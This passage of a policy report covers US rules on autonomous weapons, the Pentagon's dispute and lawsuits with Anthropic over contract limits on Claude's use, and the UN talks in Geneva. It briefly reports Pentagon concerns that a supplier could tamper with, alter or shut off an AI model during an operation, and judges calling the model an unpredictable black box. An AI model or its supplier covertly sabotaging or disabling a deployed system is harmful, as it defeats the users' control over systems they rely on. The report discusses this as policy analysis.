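The bill would rely heavily on the Pentagon's office for operational testing, DOT&E, to check that weapons work in realistic conditions. But the administration's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, and Hegseth had already ordered it to cut its staff by about half in 2025. The armed services run many tests themselves, so testing would continue, but the cuts would mainly weaken independent checks on those tests. DOT&E reported that the Patriot had missed its reliability threshold and required more expertise than the Army's training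 provided. A service that wants its weapon approved has less reason to publicise such findings.

A committee's draft is not binding until both houses pass it and the president signs it. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress "could make a difference" by passing a law on the human role in decisions to use force.

### May a supplier set limits?

Directive 3000.09 has no rule on whether a company may restrict what the armed forces do with its software. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about this question. US defence and intelligence agencies had since 2024 used the company's large language model, Claude, a program trained on large amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks. Anthropic's contract terms for the Pentagon barred two uses, "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

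The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include a clause allowing any lawful use.

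Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later remarked that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

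Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that the leading AI systems of the day were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said publicly that it did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, but it continued to demand permission for all lawful uses.

The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. In an earlier ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted that the government had never before applied this designation to an American company.

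Anthropic told the Pentagon that it based its proposals on its understanding of how Claude behaves and fails, and that it was not second-guessing military expertise. It accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. The restriction was narrow enough that people could still use Claude to analyse intelligence and plan attacks. NOTUS cites reports that Claude helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US operation against Iran.

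The Pentagon argued that elected leaders and the law should determine how the country fights. If each supplier could add its own conditions, commanders might have to check a company's terms before using a weapon. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. He also warned that a hostile supplier could tamper with its model. The department has a legitimate interest in avoiding both problems, and it can choose suppliers that accept its terms.

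The two sides may have been closer on autonomous weapons than their language suggested. If the Pentagon really did not want weapons without human involvement, Anthropic's restriction would have ruled out little that it wanted to do at the time. But "human involvement" can mean that a person approves each attack or only that someone launches the weapon, and the directive allows the second. The Pentagon may also have objected more to a supplier having a veto than to this particular limit.

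No published test shows whether Claude was reliable enough for use in a weapon. Anthropic gave no error rate for that use, and the Pentagon published no evidence that the model could do the job. This made Anthropic's position easier to defend, because anyone who says a weapon is safe needs thousands of relevant trials to support the claim. The Pentagon could fairly reply that its own tests and reviews exist to settle such questions, and that a model too unreliable to attack targets in a town might be good enough for a more limited task.

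Amodei's statement was about the models of February 2026. It does not automatically apply to Mythos, a new model that Anthropic announced in April. But a model's progress at writing software or answering questions does not show how often it would mistake a civilian for a soldier.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had issued two designations. Anthropic (2026) explained in a brief that the designations rest on different laws. The California court considered a defence procurement law, and the federal appeals court in Washington considered the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act.

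The California court temporarily blocked the first designation on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns an adversary who might sabotage a system.

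The evidence that Anthropic might sabotage Claude was thin. Michael had warned that the company might alter or shut off the model during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to the model once the Pentagon was using it, the government pointed instead to the risk of a tampered update. But a new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. Michael had also emailed Amodei on 4 March, after the formal designation, to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin's order leaves the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic by lawful means.

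The appeals court reached the opposite result under the other law. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued, because it did not want to manage how the department obtained vital AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for it.

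Both sides had therefore relied on Claude's unpredictability. Anthropic thought Claude too unpredictable to run an autonomous weapon, while Katsas and Rao suggested that this unpredictability gave the Pentagon a reason to distrust Anthropic. If the second argument is right, it would also apply to suppliers of other black-box models, because the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other such model. Anthropic differed from those suppliers in that the government did not trust the company.

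The rulings concern different procurement laws, so they can differ on those laws without contradicting each other. They are harder to reconcile on the Constitution. Lin held that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, while the appeals court found that Hegseth had not exceeded any constitutional limit. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to reconsider the case. It argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case record, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, still listed the case as open in mid-November.

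The two courts decided whether the government could penalise Anthropic as it did, not whether AI should control weapons or whether Claude could do so reliably. Even if Anthropic ultimately won, the Pentagon would not have to accept the company's limits.

Meanwhile, the White House has made the Pentagon's position general policy. NSPM-11 directs the armed forces to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block or disable an AI system they depend on. It also requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. A supplier can still refuse to sell, but it is less able to attach conditions to a sale, so the government's own tests and reviews matter more.

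### The talks in Geneva

National rules leave each government to judge its own weapons, and many states want common limits. They have pursued these mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty to which members add protocols on particular weapons. In 1995 members added a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, before any army had widely adopted them. In 2013 they agreed to begin discussing autonomous weapons.

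The CCW works by consensus, so a single objecting state can block a decision. In March 2022, shortly after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia refused to accept the agenda for a meeting on autonomous weapons, so the other delegates had to begin their talks informally. Consensus also tends to produce weak or vague wording. Its advantage is that the states that make the weapons take part in the talks and are more likely to observe rules they have agreed to. States that wanted a full ban on antipersonnel mines wrote their own treaty outside the CCW in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

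The drafts on autonomous weapons would broadly have states prohibit weapons that cannot be used in line with the laws of war and regulate the others. For the regulated weapons, the experts settled on the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term "judgment" with "control", the term many supporters of a treaty prefer.

"Context-appropriate" reasonably allows a ship's gun to have less supervision than a drone searching a town. On its own, the phrase is as open-ended as the American standard, but the drafts make it more definite by linking it to limits on a weapon's targets, area and time of operation. Those limits matter more than the choice between "judgement" and "control", because an inspector or a court could check whether a state had set a boundary or a time limit.

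#### What the main parties want

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict and on those that target people. It would allow others under strict conditions, such as attacking only objects that are military by nature and operating only where civilians are absent. People would also have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

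These proposals would leave most ships' guns and missile defences in service but rule out a sentry gun that fires at people by itself. They would also make it very hard to use a recognition program near towns if nobody can explain its mistakes. Separating people from objects is harder in practice because both soldiers and civilians ride in vehicles, so the Red Cross adds the condition about military objects.

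More than 120 states want a treaty on automated weapons, including Austria, Brazil, Mexico and Pakistan. They argue that existing law was written for human decisions and leaves unclear how much of a decision a person may hand to a machine. They also fear that without binding limits, each army will adopt faster weapons because its rivals have. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed. The vote shows broad concern, but some states that support more talks may not be ready to sign a treaty.

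The United States has long argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons and that countries should apply those laws through careful national reviews. It also holds that autonomy can reduce civilian harm by making attacks more precise. In 2023 it launched a legally non-binding political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which other governments could endorse.

One strong practical reason for American caution about a treaty is that compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but it is much harder to check whether a drone needs a person's approval, because a software update can remove that requirement. The evidence that some Russian V2Us had no way to contact an operator came from wreckage, after the drones had been used. Still, states have agreed to many rules of war even though nobody can verify compliance in advance, and those rules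 give courts and other governments a standard for judging an attack afterwards.

*Russia* also says that existing law is enough, and it has resisted binding rules more openly. Its position is easy to understand, since a treaty might restrict the automated drones it appears to be using in Ukraine.

China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It describes an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, works without any human involvement throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills regardless of circumstances and learns by itself beyond what people expected. If a weapon must have all these features to be banned, almost nothing now in use would qualify. Mines do not learn, for example, and a drone trained beforehand does not keep learning in flight. China could therefore support such a ban and keep developing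 munitions that find their own targets.

#### The decision of November 2026

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. "U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty" (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

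This is progress, because the experts' earlier task was only to formulate elements that an agreement might contain. But the continuing disagreement over a treaty will affect the drafting. Governments may accept stronger language in a non-binding text than in one they expect to be binding, where they will examine every word for what it might forbid them to do.

A treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the United States would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate to join. A nonbinding text could take effect sooner and might still influence national rules such as Directive 3000.09, but a government that broke it would face only criticism.

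The text is due in late 2028, and any state can still block it. If one does, supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as happened with landmines. Russia and the United States would probably not take part.
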